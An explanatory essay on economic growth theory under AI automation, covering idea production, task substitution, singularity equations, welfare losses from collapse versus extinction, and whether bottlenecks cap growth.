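# Growth Explosion, Growth Collapse and Existential Risk in Economic Analysis

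## Growth models, utility and survival: the basics

Economic growth is the rise over time in what an economy produces, usually measured per person and adjusted for inflation. In the United States it has run at about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, which doubles incomes roughly every 35 years. Growth in world output per person, however, has sped up over the past five centuries. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) warn that near-constant growth describes certain countries in a certain period and may be a poor guide to the future. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, considers it a real possibility that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate.

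Economists use growth theory to study whether long-run growth can explode or collapse. In an explosion, growth rises to a lasting rate of tens of per cent a year. In a collapse, growth falls to zero for good or output shrinks for a long time, but people survive. How much a society should give up now to make human extinction less likely is a question for welfare economics, which compares outcomes by how well off people are in them. Its tools for valuing small risks of death turn out to apply more widely than their inventors intended.

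### Capital, labour and ideas

A production function relates what an economy makes to what it uses. A common one is

Y = K^a (AL)^(1−a)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour, A is the stock of ideas, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much capital matters. If K and L both double, output doubles: a second factory with the same equipment and the same staff makes as much as the first. If only K doubles, output rises by much less. With a at one third, a usual textbook value, the gain is 26 per cent, and an economy needs eight times the capital to make twice the output. Each year's saving therefore buys a smaller and smaller proportional gain, which is why capital accumulation on its own cannot keep output per person growing in this model.

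Ideas don't have this problem because they are nonrival, meaning any number of people can use the same one at once. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) gives the example of a spreadsheet. A million workers need a million computers, but someone has to write the program only once. Income per person therefore depends on capital per person but on the total stock of ideas.

Where do new ideas come from? In the standard account, from researchers working with the ideas that already exist:

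dA/dt = αL^λA^φ

The left side is the number of new ideas per year. L here is the number of researchers, which is proportional to the labour in the production function if a fixed share of the workforce does research. The constant α sets the scale. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. Twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas if λ = 1, but only 41 per cent more if λ = 0.5. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect present research. They help if φ is above zero, as calculus helps a physicist, and hinder if it is below zero, because the easy discoveries have already been made.

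Dividing both sides by A turns this into a growth rate:

growth of A = αL^λ / A^(1−φ)

Suppose φ is below 1 and the number of researchers stays fixed. The top of the fraction does not change, the bottom grows with every discovery, and the growth rate sinks towards zero. Ideas still arrive, and A still rises without limit, but each year's additions are a smaller fraction of what people already know. The growth rate holds steady only if L^λ rises as fast as A^(1−φ). When researchers increase at n per cent a year, that happens at

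growth of A = λn / (1−φ)

If n = 0, the long-run growth rate is zero. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Research drives it, but its long-run pace depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, which depends on population growth.

The conclusion depends on φ being below 1. If φ were 1, a constant research force would give constant growth, and doubling that force (with λ = 1) would double the growth rate. Jones reports evidence against this from case studies with Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, the best known of which concerns computer chips. The density of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35 per cent a year from the early 1970s, while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. If φ had been 1, the growth rate would have risen 18-fold too. Jones (2025) calls the theory with φ below 1 a Red Queen theory of growth, after the Lewis Carroll character who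 must run to stay where she is.

How far φ is below 1 is much less certain. With λ at 1, Jones puts 1 − φ at about 0.2 for chips and about 3 for the American economy as a whole. These figures imply that a research force growing by 1 per cent a year sustains annual growth of 5 per cent in chip density, but a third of a per cent in productivity across the economy. For economy-wide productivity to grow by even 1 per cent a year, the research force must double about every 23 years.

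Jones doubts that better researchers can substitute for more researchers. If each year of schooling raises a researcher's productivity by 5 per cent, twenty years make her about 2.7 times as productive, but later researchers with the same schooling are no better. A one-off improvement like this raises the level of output without permanently raising its growth rate. The same is true of moving a larger share of people into research, since that share cannot exceed 100 per cent. Machines that do research are different because their number can grow far faster than the human population. If L includes them, the idea equation can give accelerating growth and, in some versions, an infinite stock of ideas at a finite date.

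### When one task holds back another

Whether machines that excel at some tasks can lift the whole economy depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input or task replaces another. Take a laboratory with two tasks, designing experiments and running them, of equal importance and at first equally plentiful. Machines then multiply the running of experiments by 100 while design stays as it was. The usual formula for combining the two,

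Y = (X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + X₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

gives these results (at σ = 1 it turns into a simple product of the two tasks, each raised to the power of one half):

| σ | Output after one task grows 100-fold | Output if that task becomes unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times the original | 2 times the original |
| 1 | 10 times | unlimited |
| 2 | 30 times | unlimited |

When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, a scarce task limits total output even if every other task is infinitely abundant. Jones and Tonetti (2026) call such tasks weak links in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* When the elasticity is above 1, abundant tasks make up for scarce ones.

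Economists also use σ to measure how easily capital as a whole substitutes for labour as a whole. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, note that long-run growth needs technology that makes labour more productive if this σ is at or below 1, while capital accumulation can sustain growth if it is sufficiently far above 1. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates well below 1 for the economy so far. The two elasticities are easy to confuse but need not be equal. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine can completely replace a worker at a given task, but tasks substitute poorly for one another.

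### Valuing consumption, time and risk

More output is good for people only so far as it makes them better off, and an extra thousand dollars does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Utility is the economist's measure of how well off someone is, and the curvature of utility, θ, sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls. If consumption doubles, an additional dollar is worth half as much at θ = 1 and a quarter as much at θ = 2. The usual form is

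u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ)/(1−θ)

with ū + log c in the special case θ = 1. The constant ū fixes how good it is to be alive at all, compared with a utility of zero for being dead. For θ above 1 it is also a ceiling, which no amount of consumption can lift a person past.

Pure time preference, ρ, is the rate at which welfare counts for less only because it comes later. At ρ = 1 per cent, a given amount of happiness next year weighs about 99 per cent as much as the same happiness now. Whether a government should discount future people in this way is an old dispute among economists and philosophers. It is a separate matter from discounting money, for which there is a further reason: people who expect to be richer later will value a later dollar less. The Ramsey rule, after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, combines the two:

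r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The equation comes from a person's decision about whether to save one more dollar. A year later she would have 1 + r dollars, but each would be worth less to her, by ρ because she had to wait and by θg because she is richer. She stops adding to her savings when the return just offsets these two losses. If ρ is 1 per cent, θ is 2 and growth is 2 per cent, r is 5 per cent. If growth stopped, r would be 1 per cent. If people confidently expected growth of 20 per cent a year, r would be 41 per cent.

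The remaining tool, the value of a statistical life, puts a money value on the risk of death. It is the amount people pay for a small cut in that risk, divided by the size of the cut, and not the price of any particular person's life. Someone who pays $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 risk of dying has an implied value of $10,000 ÷ 0.001, or $10 million. If a thousand people do the same, they spend $10 million in total and can expect to prevent one death.

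American government agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million or more when they set safety rules. Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that, at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's output per head, which Stanford GSB (2026) puts at around $86,000. This calculation works for small risks, where the payment takes up little of a person's budget, but fails for large ones, since hardly anyone could pay $10 million to escape certain death. A 1 per cent risk lies somewhere between the two.

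The value of a statistical life can also be used to set ū in the utility function. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) divides $10 million by the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live, which gives $250,000 a year, or about six times an annual consumption of $40,000. If today's consumption is set to 1 and θ to 2, ū must be 7 for a year of life to be worth six years' consumption. His later paper puts consumption at $56,000, which lowers the ratio to about four and a half. Economists can thus use people's ordinary choices about small dangers to estimate how bad death is relative to poverty, and then use the same number to calculate how bad it would be for everyone to die.

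### Welfare with a survival term

In the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, whose larger concern is why societies underinvest in preventing extinction, puts these pieces together in one expression:

W = E ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt

The formula multiplies the utility of consumption at each date by the survival term S, which is 1 while humanity exists and 0 ever after. It then discounts the product at rate ρ and adds up the results over all future time. E is the expected value, an average over possible futures weighted by their probabilities.

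The average of S at any date is the probability that humanity has survived until then. That probability depends on the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per year given survival so far. A constant hazard rate has the same effect as extra impatience. If ρ is 1 per cent and utility is constant, the whole future is worth 100 times this year's utility. A hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year reduces this to about 91 times, so removing that hazard would raise welfare by a tenth.

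A recession, a growth collapse and extinction all reduce W, by very different amounts. For a worked example, let consumption start at today's level and grow by 2 per cent a year, with ρ at 1 per cent, constant population and a year of life worth six years' consumption. The losses, as a share of total welfare, are then:

| Event | Loss at θ = 1 | Loss at θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recession: consumption 10 per cent below trend for three years | 0.04% | 0.05% |
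| Growth stops for good | 25% | 10% |
| Consumption halves and never grows again | 34% | 25% |
| Extinction in a hundred years | 46% | 38% |
| Extinction now | 100% | 100% |

A recession has little effect on total welfare because c falls and then recovers. A growth collapse does lasting damage through c, but S stays at 1 and people still have lives they value. Extinction sets S to 0 and eliminates all future welfare. At θ = 2, certain and permanent stagnation is as bad as a one-in-ten chance of immediate extinction; at θ = 1, it is as bad as a one-in-four chance. The curvature of utility matters this much because it determines how much people lose by not becoming richer.

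Leigh holds that extinction differs from other disasters in structure as well as in scale. In his equation, the structural difference is that extinction changes S. But a collapse that reduced utility to zero forever would produce the same total as extinction, even with S still at 1. Existential risk therefore needs a definition that covers more than extinction.

### A few survivors who never recover

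*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) defines existential risk as the danger that humanity dies out or suffers "an equally complete and permanent loss" of welfare. If a catastrophe killed all but 10,000 people, and their descendants lived by foraging and never rebuilt, would that be an existential catastrophe?

The loss is permanent by assumption, but whether it is complete depends on whether we measure total welfare or welfare per person. Total welfare almost vanishes, because only about one in 800,000 of some eight billion people is left. Welfare per person need not vanish if the foragers find their lives worth living. The utility function is little help in deciding whether they do. With θ at 2 and ū at 7, utility reaches zero at a seventh of present American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, yet many people live on less than that and value their lives. With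 θ at 1, it reaches zero at about $100 a year. Economists fitted these curves to the choices of people in a rich country, so there is little reason to trust them at much lower levels of consumption.

Growiec and Prettner adopt a wider definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, under which existential risk threatens humanity's long-term potential. It includes cases where survivors are locked irreversibly into a drastically inferior state and can no longer develop a civilisation, so it covers the foragers. Leigh would also count a catastrophe that prevents recovery, although S in his equation changes only at extinction. The foragers' case also qualifies under the narrower definition if the loss is measured in total welfare, because almost none would remain. The two definitions differ on cases such as a billion people living permanently at a tenth of today's incomes. This terrible outcome might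 end all hope of anything better, but it is a growth collapse under the narrower definition because a great deal of human welfare would remain.

Nobody could know at the time, either, that the survivors would never recover. Ten thousand people might rebuild, given a thousand years. How much that possibility adds to W depends almost entirely on ρ. If ρ is 1 per cent a year, welfare a thousand years away has about one 22,000th of the weight of welfare today, so the eventual recovery adds next to nothing. If ρ is zero, a recovery that lasted long enough would make up for most of the loss, and nearly all the welfare at stake would depend on whether anyone survived.

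## Growth explosion and economic singularity

A claim that AI will make growth explode can refer to four different paths of output. In the mildest, output rises once and then grows at its earlier rate. If a new technology raises output by 50 per cent over ten years in an economy that would otherwise grow by 2 per cent a year, growth is about 6 per cent a year for that decade and then returns to 2 per cent. Anyone reading the statistics in the fifth year would see that the growth rate had tripled and could easily mistake the increase for a permanent one.

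Growth can also move to a higher constant rate. At 20 per cent a year, output doubles in a little under four years and is some 80 million times larger after a century. That is a growth explosion, but output never becomes infinite. More extremely, the growth rate could keep rising without limit while output remains finite at every date. Output could also become infinite at a finite date, which is an economic singularity. In an early version of their review, Trammell and Korinek call ever-rising growth a Type I growth explosion and infinite output at a finite date a Type II.

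| Path of output | Example | Growth in year 50 | Year 90 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time rise | 50 per cent gain in the first ten years | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Higher constant growth | Rate goes from 2 to 20 per cent at the start | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Ever-rising growth | Rate starts at 2 per cent and itself rises by 2 per cent a year | 5.4% | 12% | 15% |
| Economic singularity | Rate starts at 2 per cent and follows the equation below, with ε = 0.5 | 4% | 20% | no finite value |

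In year 50, the economy on its way to infinity is growing more slowly than the one that will never get there.

### Where the blow-up date comes from

The simplest equation with a singularity is

dA/dt = gA^(1+ε)

where A can stand for technology or output, g is the growth rate at the start, and ε describes how growth responds to what the economy has already achieved. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of gA^ε. If ε is zero, growth stays at g for ever. If ε is above zero, every advance raises the growth rate, which brings the next advance sooner.

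To find the path of A, collect the terms in A on one side, which gives A^(−1−ε) dA = g dt, and add up both sides from a start at A = 1:

(1 − A^(−ε)) / ε = gt

Solving for A,

A = 1 / (1 − εgt)^(1/ε)

The bracketed term shrinks over time and reaches zero at t = 1/(εg), when A becomes infinite. Before then, the growth rate of A is g/(1 − εgt).

With g at 2 per cent and ε at 0.5, the blow-up comes in year 100. After 50 years, A has reached 4 and growth is 4 per cent. After 90 years, A has reached 100 and growth is 20 per cent. After 99 years, A is 10,000 and growth is 200 per cent, whereas steady growth of 2 per cent would have brought A to only about 7. The first doubling of A takes 29 years, the second 21 and the third 15. Each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 100 years.

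The time left until the singularity is 1/(εg), where g is the current growth rate, so the date depends heavily on ε. If growth starts at 2 per cent and ε = 0.01, the singularity is 5,000 years away, and after a century growth has risen only to 2.04 per cent. This model has a singularity, but no growth explosion within the lifetime of anyone now alive. If ε is negative, growth slows. At ε = −0.5, it falls from 2 per cent to 1 per cent in a hundred years. Semi-endogenous growth theory predicts this slowdown when the number of researchers is fixed.

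The equation also rests on the assumption that growth depends on a fixed power of A. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that other forms allow the growth rate to rise for ever without a singularity. If dA/dt equals A times the logarithm of A, for example, the growth rate rises without limit but A is finite at every date. Growth of 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after would look like the approach to a singularity, but would not lead to one if the pattern continued.

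### What "infinite" can mean in a finite world

Ord doubts that anyone working in this field expects a quantity such as technology to become infinite. Trammell and Korinek note that basic physics seems to rule this out, along with endless exponential growth. An economy might still follow the model's growth curve for a while, until something the model leaves out, such as land or energy, becomes scarce.

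The height of the physical limit on A makes an enormous difference to how rich the economy ends up, but very little to when the upheaval comes. Suppose the worked example holds until A reaches the limit. If the limit is 100 times the starting level, the economy reaches it in year 90. If it is 10,000 times, the economy reaches it in year 99, and if it is a million times, about eleven months after that.

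Resource limits to growth don't look close. In their recent revision, Trammell and Korinek report that natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income, that this share is not rising appreciably, and that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. A 5,000-fold increase in energy use would take about 430 years at 2 per cent annual growth, but about 47 years at 20 per cent. An economy that learnt to make more from each unit of energy could keep growing for longer.

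Time may be a tighter constraint than energy. In a toy model from 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff supposed that machines take over making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord calls the time each round of such a loop takes the generation time, and proves that a loop with separate steps can produce a singularity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Larger gains per step cannot make up for steps of fixed length, because only finitely many steps fit before any given date. If no doubling in Solomonoff's example could take less than a month, progress would settle at a constant, though extremely high, rate of one doubling a month.

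Ord thinks a floor of this kind is likely. Some improvements to AI take seconds, but developing a new way to print chips can take decades. He finds it plausible that growth in AI capability would speed up from the pace of human research to a much faster machine pace, stay there, and finally level off. His paper is about AI capability rather than economic output, but factories and power stations also take time to build, so the objection applies at least as strongly to the economy.

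There are also measures that could go to infinity without anything strange happening. Ord's example is the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake. If the system stops making mistakes, this average becomes infinite, while the same progress measured as reliability reaches 100 per cent.

### Automating production

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began at least 200 years ago. They divide production into tasks, each done by labour until it is automated and by capital afterwards.

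They begin with a version by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. With a fixed labour force, long-run growth equals the growth rate of technology divided by one minus the automated share of tasks. If technology improves by 1 per cent a year, output grows by 1.5 per cent with a third of tasks automated, by 2 per cent with half, and by 10 per cent with nine-tenths. Output grows faster than technology because extra output is invested in machines, which produce more output, and automation extends this feedback to more of the economy.

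Unfortunately for this version, it implies that growth and capital's share of income should have been rising ever since the Industrial Revolution, whereas both were fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century. Aghion and his co-authors therefore set the elasticity below 1, so that tasks which people still perform become weak links. Suppose a constant fraction m of the remaining human tasks is automated each year. The number of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Each of them gets more and more labour, and there are fewer of them to hold output back. If saving keeps pace, output grows at a steady

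m / (1 − σ)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ at 0.5 and 1 per cent of the remaining tasks automated each year, growth is 2 per cent, much as in modern America. For growth of 20 per cent, the economy would have to automate a tenth of the remaining tasks every year. In the path that Aghion and colleagues plot, labour still earns about two-thirds of income in the long run, even though people do a vanishing fraction of the tasks. Automation on this account has driven growth for a long time without making it accelerate, and more of the same need not produce an explosion.

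Completing the job is another matter. When machines can do every task, including building more machines, output is simply proportional to capital. A technical note from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, gives the growth rate as

growth = sq − δ

where s is the share of output invested, q is the yearly output of one dollar's worth of machines, and δ is the rate at which machines wear out. Take q at 0.5, so that two dollars of machines make a dollar of output a year. If the economy invests 30 per cent of output and machines lose 5 per cent of their value a year, growth is 10 per cent. That is five times the American rate but still short of an explosion as usually defined. Growth of 25 per cent would need machines that produce their own value every year. Full automation makes an explosion possible, but its size depends on how productive and durable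 the machines are.

If technology also raises q year after year, the growth rate keeps rising. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next. An ordinary preference for spending now does not reduce saving enough to stop this. Rearranging the Ramsey rule gives a consumption growth rate of (r − ρ)/θ. In this economy the interest rate r rises with the productivity of machines, so consumption growth must keep rising too, unless the curvature θ increases without bound as people get richer.

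Trammell and Korinek add that full automation does not require a sudden leap in machine capability. If someone can build a machine that does all human work, however high its price, growing wages will eventually make it cheaper than human labor. This holds only if wages keep growing until then, and the date cannot be inferred from the argument.

If a natural resource is scarce, fully automated production cannot by itself make the growth rate rise forever, but it can still make growth much faster. If land, for example, always earns 5 per cent of income, full automation turns technological progress of 1 per cent a year into growth of 20 per cent. That is more than ten times the 1.5 per cent that the same progress gives with capital at its present share of about a third.

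### Automating research

When machines do research as well, better technology gives the economy more output, more output pays for more machines, and the machines find better technology. Growth explodes if this loop is strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Trammell and Korinek restate a result of Aghion and his co-authors that gives the exact condition when labour is fixed. Let output be proportional to AK^a, and let

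growth of A be proportional to K^b / A^(1−φ)

Here a is the weight of capital in production, b is its weight in research, and 1 − φ measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Capital grows in line with output, so K is proportional to AK^a, which means that K rises as A^(1/(1−a)). Putting this into the research equation makes the growth of A proportional to A raised to the power

ε = b/(1−a) − (1−φ)

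This is the ε in the blow-up equation. A positive ε gives a singularity, exactly zero gives constant growth, and a negative ε gives fading growth.

A rough illustration can use Jones's figure of 3 for 1 − φ in the American economy. With a at one third, ε is −1.5 even when research depends entirely on capital (b = 1), so automating research alone doesn't sustain growth. When automation raises capital's weight in both production and research, ε turns positive once both weights pass three-quarters. If production is fully automated apart from a 5 per cent share for natural resources, 1/(1−a) is 20, and ε is positive once capital's weight in research exceeds 0.15. The result is therefore much more sensitive to automation in production, such as factory and construction work, than the usual picture of AI improving itself would suggest.

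Research could still explode by itself in a field where ideas get harder to find only slowly. Jones's figure for how quickly this happens is 0.2 for computer chips instead of 3, and a model that used 0.2 for the whole economy would have a singularity even with human workers in production. Trammell and Korinek also suggest that one large, closely connected AI system may duplicate less work than thousands of separate human researchers do. But they point out that research may need information that only real economic activity generates, in which case even a vast number of brilliant machine researchers would have to wait for it.

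The loop might fail in two further ways. First, some discoveries depend on experiments that must be done in sequence. If this limits the speed of progress, extra researchers bring growth closer to the limit but cannot raise it. Second, a firm that invents a better product earns a profit only until a rival improves on it. If automated research shortens that period towards zero, firms have little reason to invest. Aghion and colleagues show that AI could slow or even end growth in this way if some steps in research still need people. It is unclear how much this would limit growth in practice, since governments and non-profit bodies also fund research and could fund more.

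Trammell and Korinek's classification, restated in the terms used here, combines these cases. It assumes that capital grows faster than population and that technological effort shifts towards improving machines once they can replace labour in production. The research-only rows assume a growing population.

| What machines can replace | Condition | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Labour in production | No resource limit | Ever-rising |
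| Labour in production | Natural resources keep a fixed share of income | Higher constant rate |
| Labour in research | λ below 1 − φ | Higher constant rate |
| Labour in research | λ equal to 1 − φ | Ever-rising |
| Labour in research | λ above 1 − φ | Singularity |
| Labour in research | Experiments must run one after another | Higher constant rate |
| Labour in research | Rivals quickly erode innovators' profits | Uncertain |
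| Labour in both | Very weak research feedback and a fixed resource share | Higher constant rate or ever-rising |
| Labour in both | Otherwise | Singularity |

The research-only results also describe a fully automated economy in which output cannot rise without more effective use of natural resources. Despite full automation, growth in that economy eventually slows if λ, the exponent on research effort, is below 1 − φ. Trammell and Korinek still expect a substantial period of accelerating growth first, because natural resources earn such a small share of income today. They attach no probabilities to the rows. A reader who thinks full automation of both production and research is likely will find a singularity in the relevant row, which is best understood as rapid acceleration towards limits that the model omits.

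### The argument from history

Nobody has observed a fully automated economy, but the economist Michael Kremer claims that growth once led to faster growth. His paper *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) covers a million years of human history. His model assumes that more people have more ideas and that, since ideas are nonrival, technology grows at a rate proportional to population. It also assumes that better technology feeds more people, and that before modern times population grew until income per person was back near subsistence. Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to population itself, which is the blow-up equation with ε equal to 1.

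Ord summarises Kremer's finding that, over the last million years, population growth was roughly proportional to the number of people alive. Kremer also looked for a natural experiment in the populations that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. When Europeans reconnected them after 1500, their ranking by technology matched their ranking by size. Eurasia and Africa came first, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, while the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. This fits the premise that more people have more ideas, but there are only a handful of cases, and the regions also differed in their crops, animals and climate.

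The economist Robin Hanson (2000) reads the same long history differently in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*. He models world output as a few periods of constant growth separated by abrupt changes. Output doubled roughly every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, about every 900 years under farming, and about every 15 years under industry. Another jump like either of the earlier ones would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson calls this suggestion weak. It rests on only two transitions, and the model includes no mechanism to explain why a third should come or how large it would be. His account does show that growth could explode without a singularity, by jumping to a higher constant rate.

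In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, David Roodman (2020), then at Open Philanthropy, returned to a single accelerating curve but added random shocks. He fitted it to estimates of world output over the past 12,000 years. In the central projection, output becomes infinite around 2047. Roodman does not offer this as a literal forecast, because he takes an infinite result to mean that the model leaves something out. But he also takes the fit as a reason to doubt that steady growth is the natural state of the world economy.

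All three arguments depend on figures that nobody recorded at the time. Researchers infer ancient populations from scattered archaeological remains and from guesses about how many people the land could support. To estimate ancient output, they usually multiply those populations by an assumed income near subsistence. A curve fitted to early output is therefore mostly a curve fitted to estimated population, and the assumption about income is one of Kremer's premises. Under any plausible revision of the data, growth is faster now than it was in the Stone Age. But the data are too poor to show whether growth sped up smoothly, as Kremer and Roodman suppose, or in Hanson's jumps.

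The recent evidence is far better and counts against the simple curve. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted almost the same equation to world population and found that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Their formula gives about 200 billion people for the start of that year, but the actual figure is roughly eight billion. World population growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent. Growth in world output has also slowed, from around 5 per cent a year in the 1960s to around 3 per cent.

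Defenders of the historical argument have a good explanation for the slowdown. Once incomes rose well above subsistence, people had fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra researchers. Kremer built this change into his own model. On this reading, the feedback loop might work again if something other than population growth turned extra output into more research. Hanson's account predicts constant growth within a mode, so it has less to explain.

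AI could supply the missing link in the loop. Trammell and Korinek observe that their model of an automated economy with a natural resource becomes Kremer's if people replace the machines. An economy can turn output into machines much faster than into adults, and while parents want fewer children as they get richer, investors do not want fewer machines. But machines must be able to replace people at nearly every step of the loop, including building more machines, because even a few essential tasks that still need people would limit growth.

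Even a restored loop might be too weak to make growth accelerate. Suppose land took a third of output in farming societies. With income held at subsistence, population would then rise with the cube of technology. If 1 − φ had been 3 then too, the growing number of thinkers would have exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and technology would have grown at a constant rate. Its growth appears to have accelerated, so either ideas were easier to find than they are in modern America, or a growing share of people worked on finding them. The second explanation gives less reason to expect another acceleration, because a share cannot rise above 100 per cent. If the first is right, a machine economy would start with the harder problems that remain, and would need a stronger loop than the one that took humanity from foraging to industry.

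## Whether bottlenecks prevent a growth explosion

One can expect machines to outdo people at most tasks and still doubt that growth will explode. The argument is that making almost anything takes many different tasks, that these tasks substitute poorly for one another, and that some of them will not be automated for a long time. If all three claims are true, the tasks that people still do limit output, and it grows moderately however fast machines improve at everything else.

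Aghion and colleagues take the idea from the economist William Baumol's "cost disease". A string quartet needs as many players today as it did in Beethoven's time. As wages rise elsewhere, the quartet gets more expensive, and activities like it absorb a growing share of spending. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between AI researchers and economists to this kind of reasoning. The researchers expect very large effects within decades or even years, while economists publish models in which output is 4 per cent higher by 2040.

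### What unlimited software would be worth

The first two premises already give a formula. Suppose machines supply one group of tasks without limit and nothing else changes. Raising output to the power (σ−1)/σ turns the usual formula for combining tasks into a sum:

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = term for the unlimited tasks + term for all other tasks

In competitive markets, each group's part of this sum equals its share of income. With σ below 1 the exponent is negative, so a group's term shrinks as its supply grows and vanishes when the supply is unlimited. If that group earned a share s, a fraction 1 − s of the sum remains. Undoing the exponent gives

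new output / old output = (1−s)^(σ/(σ−1))

If the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5, making tasks with a share s of output unlimited multiplies output by 1/(1−s). Software makes up about 2 per cent of American output, so unlimited free software would make the country about 2 per cent richer. For output to double, the unlimited tasks would need a share of 50 per cent. Intuitively, people who spend 2 per cent of their income on something can't save much more than that when it becomes free, unless they can use it in place of other things.

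| Share of output, s | Gain at σ = 0.3 | Gain at σ = 0.5 | Gain at σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| One third (all cognitive work) | 19% | 50% | 3.4 times the original |
| 50% | 35% | 2 times the original | 8 times the original |
| 95% | 3.6 times the original | 20 times the original | 8,000 times the original |

The one-third share is a rough guess by Jones and Tonetti, who suppose that half of all labour income goes to work that a person could do remotely at a computer. With that share and their σ of 0.3, unlimited cognitive work by machines would raise output by less than a fifth.

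That gain is surprisingly small, partly because the calculation assumes that nothing else changes. If machines did all cognitive work, the people who now do it would look for other jobs. If they all moved into the remaining human tasks and were as good at them as the present workers, labour in those tasks would double, and the gain at σ = 0.3 would be 48 per cent instead of 19. New investment would raise output further. But this would still be a single rise in the level of output. A model of growth has to let the set of automated tasks expand.

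### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti first look at past automation. In their model, a firm automates a task when a machine and a worker cost the same, so it saves money only later, as the machine keeps improving and the worker hardly does. For example, a graduate today without a computer is probably not much better at inverting a matrix than a graduate in 1950 was.

Total factor productivity is the part of output that economists cannot put down to more capital or more labour. In the model its growth has two parts:

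productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and any general improvement. The lead is how many percentage points a year faster machines improve than people. In American private business from 1950 to 2023, productivity grew by 1.2 per cent a year and capital earned 35 per cent of income. Jones and Tonetti put the baseline at no more than −0.1 per cent and the lead at no less than 3.6 points, so improvement in machines accounts for all of the growth.

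They reach these two figures indirectly. As machines take over tasks, the same workforce concentrates on the remaining ones, which makes labour look more productive. If firms automate 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, this alone raises measured labour productivity by 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 per cent. The actual rise was 2.3 per cent, so none of it is left to attribute to the baseline.

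The central finding depends on the 1.7 per cent rate of automation, which no statistical agency measures. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By this count, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti rightly call the measurement heroic. If the true rate was half as fast, the minimum lead of machines over people drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the finding nearly disappears.

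They also estimate that if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87 per cent of productivity growth would have been lost. This lower bound is 57 per cent when σ is 0.1 and above 100 per cent when σ is 0.5, which would mean falling productivity. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the pair gave in February, attributes about half of past growth to automation. Their January draft put machines' lead at 5 points or more, while the March draft put it at 3 in the industry where it was smallest. The direction of the result has stayed the same in each revision, but the estimates are not precise to two digits.

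### From past automation to future growth

The second half of the paper turns this into a forecast by adding the feedback loop between research and automation. Jones and Tonetti run the model twice, starting in 2020. In one run, machines keep the lead over people that they have had in private business. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, with a lead of 9.5 points. Jones calls this second run "Moore's Law Everywhere" in slides from May 2026, where the numbers differ from those in the earlier March draft.

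| Simulated result | March draft | May slides |
|---|---|---|
| Past pace: income per person in 2060, against steady growth | 13% higher | 15% higher |
| Computer pace: growth at the start | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| Computer pace: growth in 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Computer pace: growth in 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Computer pace: income per person in 2040, against steady growth | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |

In the March draft, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075 if machines keep improving at their past pace. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. But this second simulation starts with growth of more than 4 per cent in 2020, when the actual American trend was about 2 per cent, so its dates are better read as delays. Growth would approach or pass 10 per cent about twenty years after machines everywhere began to improve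 as computers have, and income would become infinite within forty years.

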